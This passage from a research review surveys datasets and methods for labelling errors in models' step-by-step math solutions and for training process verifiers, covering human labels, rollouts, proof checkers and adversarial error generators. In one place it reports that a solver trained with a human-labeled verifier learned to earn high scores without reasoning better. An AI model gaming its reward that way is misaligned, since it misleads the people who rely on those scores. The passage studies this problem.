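Several smaller collections answer questions that PRM800K and ProcessBench leave open. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, asked annotators to locate and explain the first error in each wrong solution. *MR-Ben* (2024) extends the task beyond mathematics. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, released BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of puzzles that need no expertise. Hard2Verify uses recent olympiad problems and the strongest models its makers could get.

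| Dataset | Problems | Solutions written by | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics, with some problems reversed or answered in code | MetaMath-7B | Whether the solution is right, first error, reason | 2,999 solutions |
| MR-Ben | Physics, chemistry, logic, coding and other subjects | Models that Pandit and colleagues rate as weak | Human step labels | 5,975 questions |
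| BIG-Bench Mistake | Word sorting, object tracking, logical deduction, arithmetic, bracket matching | PaLM 2 | First error (mostly by software for brackets) | 2,186 solutions |
| Hard2Verify | Olympiad problems from 2024 on, 78.5% of the samples open-ended | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Every step | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |

The written reasons in MR-GSM8K showed that models can locate an error without explaining it correctly, so scores that count only the location can overstate what a model understands. GPT-4-Turbo found the first error in 48.8% of flawed solutions and also gave the right reason in 46.3%, so it correctly explained nearly all the errors it found. Llama3-8B found the first error in 29.1% but also gave the right reason in only 15.0%, or about half of the errors it found.

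BIG-Bench Mistake shows that people can agree closely when mistakes are unambiguous. At least three annotators without special training labeled each solution in four of the five tasks. Their agreement ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their unambiguous mistakes, and only one of the tasks is arithmetic.

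Even there, agreement did not guarantee correct labels. An automatic check that required an exact match rejected the final answers of 255 of the 300 arithmetic solutions, but annotators marked a mistake in only 238. At least 17 solutions therefore had a rejected answer but no marked mistake. Either the annotators all missed mistakes in these solutions, or the check rejected correct answers.

In 2023, GPT-4 was the best model on BIG-Bench Mistake, judging 52.9% of solutions correctly. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) retested the benchmark with newer models trained to reason at length and found that they can identify the kind of errors it contains.

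Hard2Verify is much harder. Each of the three models wrote one step-by-step solution to each of 80 problems from ten olympiads. Mathematicians, most of them with advanced degrees, labeled every step, and each solution went through three rounds of review. They accepted a step only if it was correct and properly supported, and rejected any step that rested on an earlier mistake. By that standard, 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

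Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers. GPT-5 did best at finding the first error, with an F1 of 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer. Many weaker models failed because they accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench.

gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 61.5 to 74.6 at judging individual steps when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgments barely helped a smaller model in the same family.

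### What the labels cost, and where they stop

Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work, including reviews, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Each solution took about 60 times as long as the ROSCOE experts needed for a grade-school answer. At Hard2Verify's rate, 800,000 step labels would take more than 200,000 hours, so nobody is likely to build a dataset of olympiad proofs the size of PRM800K this way.

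Training a verifier without human labels partly answers the objection from cost, but it also weakens the case for using those labels in training. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a verifier on the solutions in PRM800K without using the human labels. They had a language model estimate where the first error was most likely to be, based on the probabilities it gave, in effect, to the words "correct" and "incorrect". The model judged several solutions together, which was more reliable than judging them one at a time. The verifier trained on these estimates was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors on ProcessBench than the same language model judging single solutions. It was also competitive with verifiers trained on human labels at choosing the best of eight attempts.

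The unsupervised verifier also did better than a human-labeled one as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. The solving model quickly learned to get high scores from the human-labeled verifier without reasoning better, which happened less often and less severely with the unsupervised one. So the natural attempts in PRM800K may be more useful for training than the labels that people attached to them. But Gadetsky and colleagues still needed the human labels in ProcessBench to measure how well their verifier located errors. Spending two and a half hours on each solution is easier to justify for a test of 200 solutions that many teams will reuse than for training data.

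Another criticism is that most of these labels stop at the first error. Stopping there avoids arguments over later steps, and it saved Lightman and colleagues work and kept their comparison with answer-only training simple. But a verifier can't learn from such data to find a second, unrelated mistake, and the data can't be used to test whether it would. Hard2Verify labels the later steps, but its strict rule gives the same label to a new mistake and to a valid deduction from an earlier mistake.

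First-error labels are also less suited to recent models, which often try an idea, notice that it fails and go back. Zhang and colleagues argue that a verifier reading only up to the current step will mistake the abandoned attempt for the first error. In their analysis, letting the verifier read the later steps cut the share of errors it put in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%.

### Ageing

Natural errors come from particular models, and those models go out of use. The solutions in ProcessBench come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, argue that specialized verifiers also go out of date, because they learn from old solutions and start from old base models. Updating them takes a lot of computation even when no people do the labeling, as one automatic labeling pipeline used an estimated 17 billion input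 and output tokens. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues prefer to take a recent general model and adjust its strictness by altering its internal activations while it checks a solution.

Results on Hard2Verify seem to support them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large specialized verifier, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer general model less than half the size, scored 50.5 on Hard2Verify without special training. But the benchmarks differ in problem difficulty and label strictness as well as in the models that wrote the solutions, so the 41-point fall can't be attributed to ageing alone.

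A comparison within Hard2Verify is cleaner because the problems and marking rules stay the same. The three models that wrote the solutions also served as verifiers, and all three were best at catching the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most mistakes in Gemini's solutions. A verifier's score on errors from weak models will therefore tend to overstate its ability. Planted errors have the same problem, since even newly planted ones may not resemble the mistakes of newer models.

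A 2026 verifier trained on PRM800K scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, which shows that old labels can still be useful. But that score only measures how well labels from 2023 work on mistakes from 2024.

### Natural data are selected too

These datasets contain the mistakes left after several rounds of filtering. Each round was more likely to keep some mistakes than others, so the datasets are not a representative record of how models go wrong.

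The datasets first filter solutions by their final answer. In the main phase of PRM800K, labelers saw mostly solutions with wrong answers, and in four of the five BIG-Bench Mistake tasks, 85% of the solutions have wrong answers by design. ProcessBench fixed the share of wrong answers at half. Keeping only solutions with wrong answers would have excluded 259 of its 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, about a third, because they reached the right answer.

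PRM800K then favored mistakes that its own PRM had failed to detect. This is sensible for training, but it means that the frequency of each type of error in PRM800K can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 made it. Careless slips, which a PRM learns to detect early, should be rarer in the dataset than in GPT-4's ordinary output. Hard2Verify filtered its solutions for readability. It kept 200 of a possible 240 (three for each of 80 problems), after removing, among others, those that packed the argument into a few long steps. Gaps may well be hardest to spot in such dense proofs.

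The filter for agreement is the most troubling because it removes the mistakes that people dispute. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have biased ProcessBench against particularly hard problems. The filter probably also makes the benchmark easier than real use, where a verifier has to deal with the discarded 30% as well. Requiring less agreement would not fix this, because a test that scores exact locations needs one location to score against. The team could have kept the disputed solutions in a separate set with all five verdicts attached, so that others could check whether verifiers are less certain about the solutions on which experts disagree.

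Planting has an advantage here because the location of the change is recorded, even if five experts reading the proof would point to different lines. The experts could still disagree about whether the change counts as an error.

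## The case for natural mistakes labelled by machine, and for adversarial errors

Some researchers see no need to choose between cheap planted errors and expensive human labels, because where a mistake comes from is separate from who or what labels it. One alternative is to use the models' own solutions and have a machine find the mistakes. Another is to keep planting errors, but train the model that plants them by rewarding it for mistakes that a verifier misses.

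With either method, researchers can update the data when new models appear. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress this advantage over human labels in *SPC*, which introduces a critic trained on adversarial errors.

### Rollout labels

The best-known machine labels come from *Math-Shepherd*, which Wang, Li and colleagues released in 2023. The idea is that a solver should still be able to reach the right answer after a good step. To label step t, a model takes the problem and the solution up to that step and finishes the solution n times. The score of the step is

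qₜ = (completions that end in the right answer) / n

A soft label is this score itself. A hard label turns it into a verdict of right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions and counted a step as correct if at least one of them succeeded. Suppose a model does this for the slip in Ana's solution, where the right answer is $12:

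| Step | Completions reaching $12 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| 4 × 2 = 6 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
| 20 − 6 = 14 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

The hard labels put the first error at step 3, one step too late, because two completions reached $12 from a wrong step. One may have corrected the multiplication. The other may have kept the mistake and made a second one, 20 − 6 = 12, which also counts as a success because the method checks only the answer.

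Hard problems cause the opposite mistake. If a solver reaches the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight completions will fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the correct step will be labelled "wrong". If the solver recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the wrong step will be labelled "correct" about 57% of the time. The method can't distinguish these two situations because it measures only the solver's chance of success. More completions would not help under this rule, because with 64 of them almost every step in either situation would be labelled "correct".

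A stricter threshold would catch more wrong steps but also label more correct ones as wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and their verifiers got worse as the threshold rose.

Rollouts also take a lot of computation, since a nine-step solution needs 72 completions, and they don't work for proofs.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people

Zheng and colleagues found that human labels beat Math-Shepherd's on ProcessBench, but the two verifiers they compared had different base models. Zhang and colleagues removed that difference by starting every verifier from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For training data, they used Math-Shepherd's data, PRM800K, and a new collection of 860,000 solutions that they labeled twice, once by rollouts and once by having a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step. They scored the verifiers by F1 on ProcessBench.

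| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new solutions) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (same new solutions) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

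With the same base model, the gap between Math-Shepherd and PRM800K was 27.6 points, slightly larger than the original 25. The difference in base models therefore explains less of the original gap than it seemed to. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the two datasets also contain different solutions.

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The judge's labels were better overall but worse on GSM8K, where the rollout labels were better than even the human ones. This fits the arithmetic above. A solver nearly always succeeds from a correct step on easy problems, so eight failures are good evidence of a mistake, but on olympiad problems they may just mean that the problem is hard. The verifier trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted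 97.1%.

ProcessBench also contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, compared with 38.2% for the verifier trained on human labels.

But the order reversed when the verifiers had to choose the best of eight solutions. The verifier trained on the new rollout labels chose a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human labels. These differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test rewards a verifier for accepting bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. A gain in solver accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has become better at finding errors.

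To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error. Only about 40% of the solutions passed, but a verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then used the same filter to build its released PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, while the verifier trained from the same starting model on human labels scored 56.5.

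Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that labels from a stronger model only pass on what that model can already do. But the released PRM also beat its judge, which scored 61.2 as a critic despite being ten times as large. Agreement between two unreliable methods seems to have produced better labels than either could alone.

### Labels from proof checkers

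Rollouts and model judges only estimate whether a step is correct. Kamoi and colleagues wanted labels that a program could guarantee, without the "artificial and unnatural errors" that they associate with altered solutions. Their method, FoVer, has small language models solve problems in formal notation and then checks each step with Z3, an automatic logic solver, or Isabelle, a proof assistant. Chi and Wang also used formal logic, but they planted the errors, whereas FoVer labels mistakes the models make on their own.

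One of their examples has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A model has to show that C is true. In step 1 it derives B from "A implies B" and A. In step 2 it derives C from B and "A implies B". To check a step, Z3 looks for a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. It finds no such case for step 1, but it finds one for step 2, in which A and B are true and C is false, so step 2 gets the label "wrong".

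C does follow from the three premises, but the model cited "A implies B" where it needed "B implies C". Z3 therefore caught an unjustified step that rollouts would probably have labeled correct because its conclusion is true. Because Z3 checks each step separately, it can also label steps after the first error.

Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labeled steps in this way, half of them wrong, from logic exercises and grade-school word problems. They measured verifiers by AUROC, the probability that a verifier scores a random correct step higher than a random wrong one (50 is chance). On ProcessBench, training raised AUROC from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH alone, the Qwen verifier improved from 73.6 to 84.5, although it had trained on nothing harder than school arithmetic and simple logic. So at least some of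 what a verifier learns from formal mistakes helps it judge reasoning written in prose.

Human labels still seem to have an advantage here. In an earlier version of *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*, the Qwen verifier reached an AUROC of 87.6, compared with 92.0 for a verifier trained on PRM800K and 95.3 for the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. The latter two started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, which probably accounts for part of the difference. AUROC also makes verifiers look better than F1 does. The verifier trained on PRM800K, for example, has an F1 of 56.5.

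Formal labels can make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step gave 245 ÷ 45 as 5.44 instead of 5.444…, which did not affect the argument. Training the verifier on FoVer lowered its score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

The errors may also not be entirely natural. The models made them without being told to, but in a notation they seldom use. In the earlier version, the small models solved word problems in prose, and a larger model translated their solutions into Isabelle. The labels were correct for the translations, but the larger model could have introduced errors that were not in the original solutions.

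### Proofs in prose, checked by Lean

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get closer to natural errors by having a model write the prose and the formal version together. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 for some theorems, writes a numbered proof of a given statement in one pass, pairing each sentence with a line of code for Lean, another proof assistant. The model gets no feedback from Lean while writing, because it would use that feedback to fix its mistakes or would give up, and the dataset would lose the errors it is meant to collect. Lean then checks the lines in order, and the first line that fails marks the first wrong step in the prose.

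A line can also fail because of a coding mistake even when the mathematics is sound. A second model call therefore uses Lean's error message to classify the failure. If only the code is at fault, the model gets one chance to repair it. The final dataset, LeanPRM, has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 are flawed, and 152,005 labeled steps, about 80 times as many as Hard2Verify.

Some flawed steps contained words that revealed the flaw, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". A verifier could learn to spot those words without checking the mathematics, so the team removed the proofs that contained them. This filter removed 55.2% of the flawed proofs generated with an earlier method and 2.3% of those generated with the final one.

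Lean checks the code exactly, but the label applies to the sentence beside the code, and a sound sentence can have code that fails. When Claude Opus 5 audited 47 proofs labeled as flawed, without seeing the labels, it found no error in 20 of them. Most of the doubtful cases came from failures such as applying a library theorem in the wrong form, and the team removed every proof that first failed in one of these ways. Even in the two largest classes of mathematical error that remained, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. It may be wrong about some of these, but the researchers attribute most of them to sound steps whose code failed, so quite a lot of label noise evidently remains.

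The labelling rules also produce some odd labels. One proof stops after 19 steps without reaching its conclusion. Its last step only defines S as the sum of certain numbers, but the dataset labels that step incorrect because the argument ends there.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B on LeanPRM and on PRM800K with the same method and the same number of updates. Each row below has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

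| Test | Untrained | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the first row is weak evidence. The next two are stronger evidence because people labeled or graded those proofs. On ProcessBench, however, 10,000 proofs with Lean labels improved the model by less than a point, and an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. The stricter labels on missing justifications may partly explain this, but ProcessBench also resembles PRM800K more closely, since both consist largely of short solutions with a final answer.

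That resemblance makes it hard to tell what the experiment shows about labels. LeanPRM contains proofs labelled by Lean, while PRM800K contains short solutions labelled by people, so either difference could explain the results. Training on the same proofs with labels from a model judge would help separate the two effects, but the researchers say they have not done this. They also note that Claude made every error in the dataset, so the errors may cover too narrow a range.

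### Training without step labels

If machine labels are this noisy, it may be better to do without them. Jia and colleagues train a PRM using only the final answer. They treat a solution as failed if any step fails. The PRM gives each step a probability pₜ that the solution has gone wrong by that point. A formula combines these into one probability for the whole solution, which training compares with whether the final answer is correct.

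The obvious formula takes the largest pₜ. When the researchers tried it, the PRM learned to judge only the last step, where it could see the whole solution, and gave trivial scores to the rest. They used a weighted average instead:

P = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Suppose the PRM gives the three steps of Ana's slip error probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With α = 1, the weights are about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41, and P is about 0.75. Since the answer is wrong, training pushes P up. Most of the push goes to the steps with high error probabilities, but every step gets some, so training also affects the PRM's scores for early steps. A small α brings the formula close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to a plain average.

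Jia and colleagues applied this to Math-Shepherd's solutions after deleting the rollout labels. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the starting model, training without step labels gave an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on the rollout labels. They chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which helped their method somewhat, but it also led by 10.6 points on the other three parts.

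In a further test on PRM800K, they reduced the human step labels to a single verdict for each solution. With a well-chosen α, a verifier trained on these verdicts came close to one trained on the full step labels. So a reliable judgment that a solution contains a mistake may be nearly as useful as knowing where the mistake is. Final answers are a less reliable substitute because, as the researchers acknowledge, right answers reached through flawed steps add noise. They also acknowledge that their method still trails PRMs trained on human labels.

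Gadetsky and colleagues also did without reference answers, using a language model that judged several solutions together. Their verifier's F1 scores were 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when the same model judged each solution separately. The gain was largest on the hardest problems, where rollout labels are weakest. However, when judging solutions together, the model could become very confident in a set of verdicts just because they all placed the error at the same step, and the researchers had to add a correction for this. They acknowledge that their verifier may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

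### Errors made to fool the verifier

Adversarial methods plant errors without anyone having to write instructions for each type of mistake. Chen and colleagues start with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One becomes a "sneaky generator", which takes a correct step and rewrites it as a wrong one. The other becomes a critic, which labels steps as right or wrong. If the critic detects the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

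The generator first learns from pairs of steps in PRM800K, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. The incorrect steps are natural mistakes labelled by humans. For each pair, GPT-4 chooses one of five types of error and writes out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, and the generator learns to imitate this. The critic's early training also uses human labels.

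The game requires each altered step to be wrong, so Chen and colleagues check this with rollouts. A solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

This rule avoids the main weakness of rollout labels. Both steps occur at the same point in the same solution, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain why one of them always fails. But the rule also restricts which errors reach the critic. It excludes the slip in Ana's solution, because two of the eight completions recovered from it. It also excludes any wrong step that leaves the answer intact, although such steps are common in solutions to hard problems. And the hardest problems will rarely supply any pairs, because the solver must usually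 succeed from the original step.

The rule can also accept a step that isn't wrong. A true statement might reduce the solver's success rate to zero by leading it to try an approach that doesn't work.

After two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy had risen from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. Both tests contain natural errors, so training on adversarial errors did improve the critic's performance on natural ones. These figures aren't F1 scores, so they can't be compared with the others in this section. The generator and critic had to be well matched. The first generator was weaker than the first critic and would have fallen further behind if both had advanced together, so the researchers used the improved generator against the original critic to produce the second round of data.

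Juneja and colleagues train a generator and a PRM in a similar contest, both built on Llama-3.1-8B. The generator alters steps in the MATH dataset's reference solutions, and a program decides whether each altered step is wrong by comparing it with the original on general similarity, names and numbers, and the order of operations. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for one that the PRM catches and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still catch older kinds of error.

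They report that solvers guided by this PRM were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than with the strongest competing PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on problems unlike the training data. On MATH problems, which resemble the training data, the method equaled or fell slightly below ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on data from tree search, with all four solvers, but on OlympiadBench it led by 3.7 to 6.4 points. That pattern supports the claim that varied, difficult errors help a verifier cope with unfamiliar problems. But these figures measure solver accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues found that models that were worse at finding errors scored higher on that measure.

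This kind of contest can also increase the number of wrong labels. Suppose the generator rewrites a step validly, but the program labels it an error. The PRM correctly accepts the step but loses a point, and the generator gains one. Ordinary label noise is more or less random, but a generator rewarded for mislabeled steps will learn to produce more of them.

### Whether adversarial errors are natural

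Chen and colleagues hope that their generator will simulate errors that matter in models' reasoning while staying hard to detect. The game doesn't guarantee that the errors will matter. The harm a mistake does in practice depends on how often a solver makes it multiplied by the chance that the verifier misses it, but the generator's reward depends only on the chance of a miss.

Suppose 20% of a solver's mistakes are misreadings of the problem, and the verifier misses half of them. Suppose also that 0.1% are a contrived error that the verifier always misses. The undetected misreadings are then 10% of all mistakes, a hundred times as many as the contrived errors. Under Chen and colleagues' rewards, however, the generator would average 0 for a misreading and +1 for the contrived error, so it would learn to stop producing misreadings.

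Lightman and colleagues avoided this when they chose solutions for PRM800K. They also looked for mistakes that their verifier missed, but only among solutions that the solver had already written, so m could never be zero. They had to wait for the solver to make a convincing mistake, whereas a generator can produce one on demand.

Both adversarial methods penalize the generator for moving too far from its starting point. Chen and colleagues start from a model that imitates natural mistakes, which gives more reason to think their errors are realistic. Juneja and colleagues' generator starts as an ordinary language model and works on reference solutions, so the penalty keeps its output close to fluent text but not to the mistakes that solvers make.

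Better scores on natural errors show that practice on adversarial errors is useful, but not that those errors are realistic, since a model could learn from errors that no solver would make. A more direct test of realism would measure how likely a solver is to write the altered steps itself, given the problem and the preceding steps.

Realism may matter less when a verifier supplies rewards for training a solver. Training then pushes the solver toward errors the verifier misses, as happened with the human-labeled verifier that Gadetsky and colleagues tested. A mistake that no model makes today could become common if a verifier keeps rewarding it. For that use, a generator that searches for errors the verifier misses may be a better guide to future mistakes than any collection of past ones.

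## Which mistakes models make, and how often

Anyone who plants errors has to decide how many of each type to plant. If that mix differs from the mix of errors solvers make, a verifier may be trained on mistakes that solvers seldom make. Several teams have counted the natural errors models make on problems with a final answer, and their counts differ considerably.

The most detailed recent count by hand comes from Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They gave the 5,000 test problems of MATH to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and sorted its 583 wrong answers using 21 classes in five groups. They left out attempts that ran past a length limit and answers that only looked different from the correct one. Some solutions belong to more than one class, so the labels add up to 634. The examples below are illustrations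 and don't come from the data.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | The solver misreads, ignores or invents a condition | Taking "3 for $2" as "2 for $3" | 185 |
| Concept knowledge | The solver misremembers a theorem or confuses two concepts | Giving a triangle's area as base × height | 32 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | The solver miscalculates, miscounts or mishandles an expression | (x + 3)² = x² + 9 | 135 |
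| Logic and reasoning | The solver uses a theorem where its conditions fail, or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | "n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4" | 230 |
| Other | The solver miscopies its own result, or the answer key is at fault | Deriving 12 and answering 21 | 52 |

Yoshida and colleagues report that arithmetic and algebra account for 23.2% of all reasoning errors. That figure is 135 error labels divided by 583 problems, and the 135 are 21.3% of all labels. Plain miscalculation, the easiest mistake to plant with a rule, accounts for only 61 labels, just under 10% of the total.

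Mistakes about conditions were more common than mistakes in arithmetic. The largest class, with 77 labels, is applying a theorem without meeting its conditions. Another 53 labels are for ignoring a condition stated in the problem, and 31 are for adding one that isn't there. One problem is to find the smallest number of eggs a friend could have, given that there are at least 200 and one is left over whether they are packed in twelves or in thirteens. The model answered 157, which is 12 × 13 + 1. Its arithmetic was right, but it ignored the "at least 200" condition. The correct answer is 313.

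This scheme has no class for solutions that omit a necessary step, but *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes one. A solver might, for example, check a formula for n = 1 and n = 2 and then use it for n = 100. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, often saw models check one or two cases and assume the rest. Missing reasoning matters more in proofs, where *ComBench* (2026) lists the lack of a central idea as the main fault in 41.2% of attempts that lost marks.

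### One step, different labels

Other papers classify errors differently. Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs understand Math?*, have separate classes for partial and complete misunderstanding, and for choosing the wrong method and misapplying the right one, but no class for faulty logic. *From Proof to Program* (2025) uses four classes: logic, assumptions, wrong strategy, and algebra or arithmetic. It has no class for misreading the problem. *Magenta* (2026) puts misreading and miscopying the problem in one class. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use only two classes: non-logical errors, which are slips in arithmetic or in copying a number, and logical errors, which are all the rest.

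Going by the published definitions, the same wrong step can get quite different labels:

| Wrong step | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| Using a² + b² = c² in a triangle with no right angle | Logic (Yoshida and colleagues) | Formula confusion (Pan and colleagues) |
| Counting the whole numbers from 5 to 12 as 12 − 5 = 7 | Arithmetic and algebra (Yoshida and colleagues) | Logical error (Shrestha and colleagues) |
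| Copying 17017 from the problem as 107017 | Interpretation or transcription (*Magenta*) | Non-logical error, like a wrong sum (Shrestha and colleagues) |
| Taking "3 for $2" as "2 for $3" | Partial misunderstanding (Singha Roy and colleagues) | Incorrect assumption (*From Proof to Program*) |

The subtraction in the second row is correct, but there are eight numbers from 5 to 12. One scheme classifies this as miscounting, which it groups with arithmetic errors, while the other classifies it as a logical error because redoing the subtraction doesn't fix it.

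These choices can change a study's conclusions. Yoshida and colleagues found few errors of concept knowledge and concluded that models use their knowledge well. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the errors of four smaller models on the same test problems, and found that the three most common mistakes were misreading the question, miscalculating, and using a formula in the wrong situation. Much of this disagreement may come from the labels. If Yoshida and colleagues had counted their 77 cases of misapplied theorems as errors of concept knowledge instead of logic, concept knowledge would have grown from 32 labels to 109 and logic would have shrunk from 230 to 153.

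### Counts from other models and problems

Two counts of model mistakes from 2026 use the same 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are all whole numbers. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 64 solutions to each problem from nemotron-3-super, an open-weight model, and had a panel of four other models list the defects. In *Magenta*, a model judged the mathematical errors of K2-Horizon-7B, a small solver that works alongside Lean.

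| | Yoshida and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Magenta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Llama-3.3-70B | nemotron-3-super | K2-Horizon-7B |
| Problems | MATH | AIME 2026 | AIME 2026 |
| Who chose the labels | People | Language models | A language model |
| Number of labels | 634 | 3,384 | 14 |
| Misunderstood problem | 29.2% | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 21.3% | 14.1% | 21.4% |

The two AIME studies' figures for misunderstood problems differ by a factor of more than eight, partly because the studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted every defect in very long solutions, including solutions that reached the right answer. Their largest class, with 927 defects, is for carrying on from a false premise, so it mostly records the consequences of other mistakes. Another 382 defects are failures of output, such as solutions that stop halfway. Without these failures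 and everything the panel classed as poor self-monitoring, which includes the 927, 1,870 defects remain. Computation errors make up 25.5% of these, close to their share in the other two studies, but misunderstandings make up only 6.0%.

The remaining gap might be a real difference between the solvers or between the judges. It might also be largely chance, because 28.6% is only four of 14 errors, and a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 8% to 58%. Wang and colleagues have far more data, but they warn that a model produced their list of classes in a single run and that another run could give different labels and counts. They tested how well such panels locate wrong steps, but not whether the panels describe the mistakes correctly.

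Even when people label the mistakes, there can be too few to compare models reliably. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub had experts judge three models on 30 problems from a college competition in Missouri. Computational errors made up 5% of the mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, 11% of those by Gemini-2.0-flash and 30% of those by DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek solved 83% of the problems correctly, and its percentages fit a total of only ten errors, three of them computational.

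*Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the mix of errors varies between models. The researchers collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models, had GPT-4o describe the errors in each, and used software to group similar descriptions into 39 clusters. Misunderstanding what the problem required made up 11.9% of the errors by GPT-3.5-turbo but 4.8% of those by o1-mini, a later reasoning model. Among the Llama 3.1 models, that share fell from 13.6% for the smallest to 8.6% for the largest. By contrast, failing to examine boundary cases did not appear among GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but made up 2.3% of GPT-4o's.

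These shares are lower than the 29% that people found in Llama-3.3-70B's work, but the two can't be compared directly because, with 39 clusters, some misreadings end up under other names, such as failing to consider all the constraints. The trend within the study is more useful, since all its numbers come from the same method.

Pan and colleagues, however, found a similar mix of errors in all four of their models. Those models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this is little evidence of how the mix changes as models get stronger. Training can also change the mix within one model. When the team fine-tuned models on ordinary correct solutions, overall accuracy rose, but some types of error, including formula confusion, became more common.

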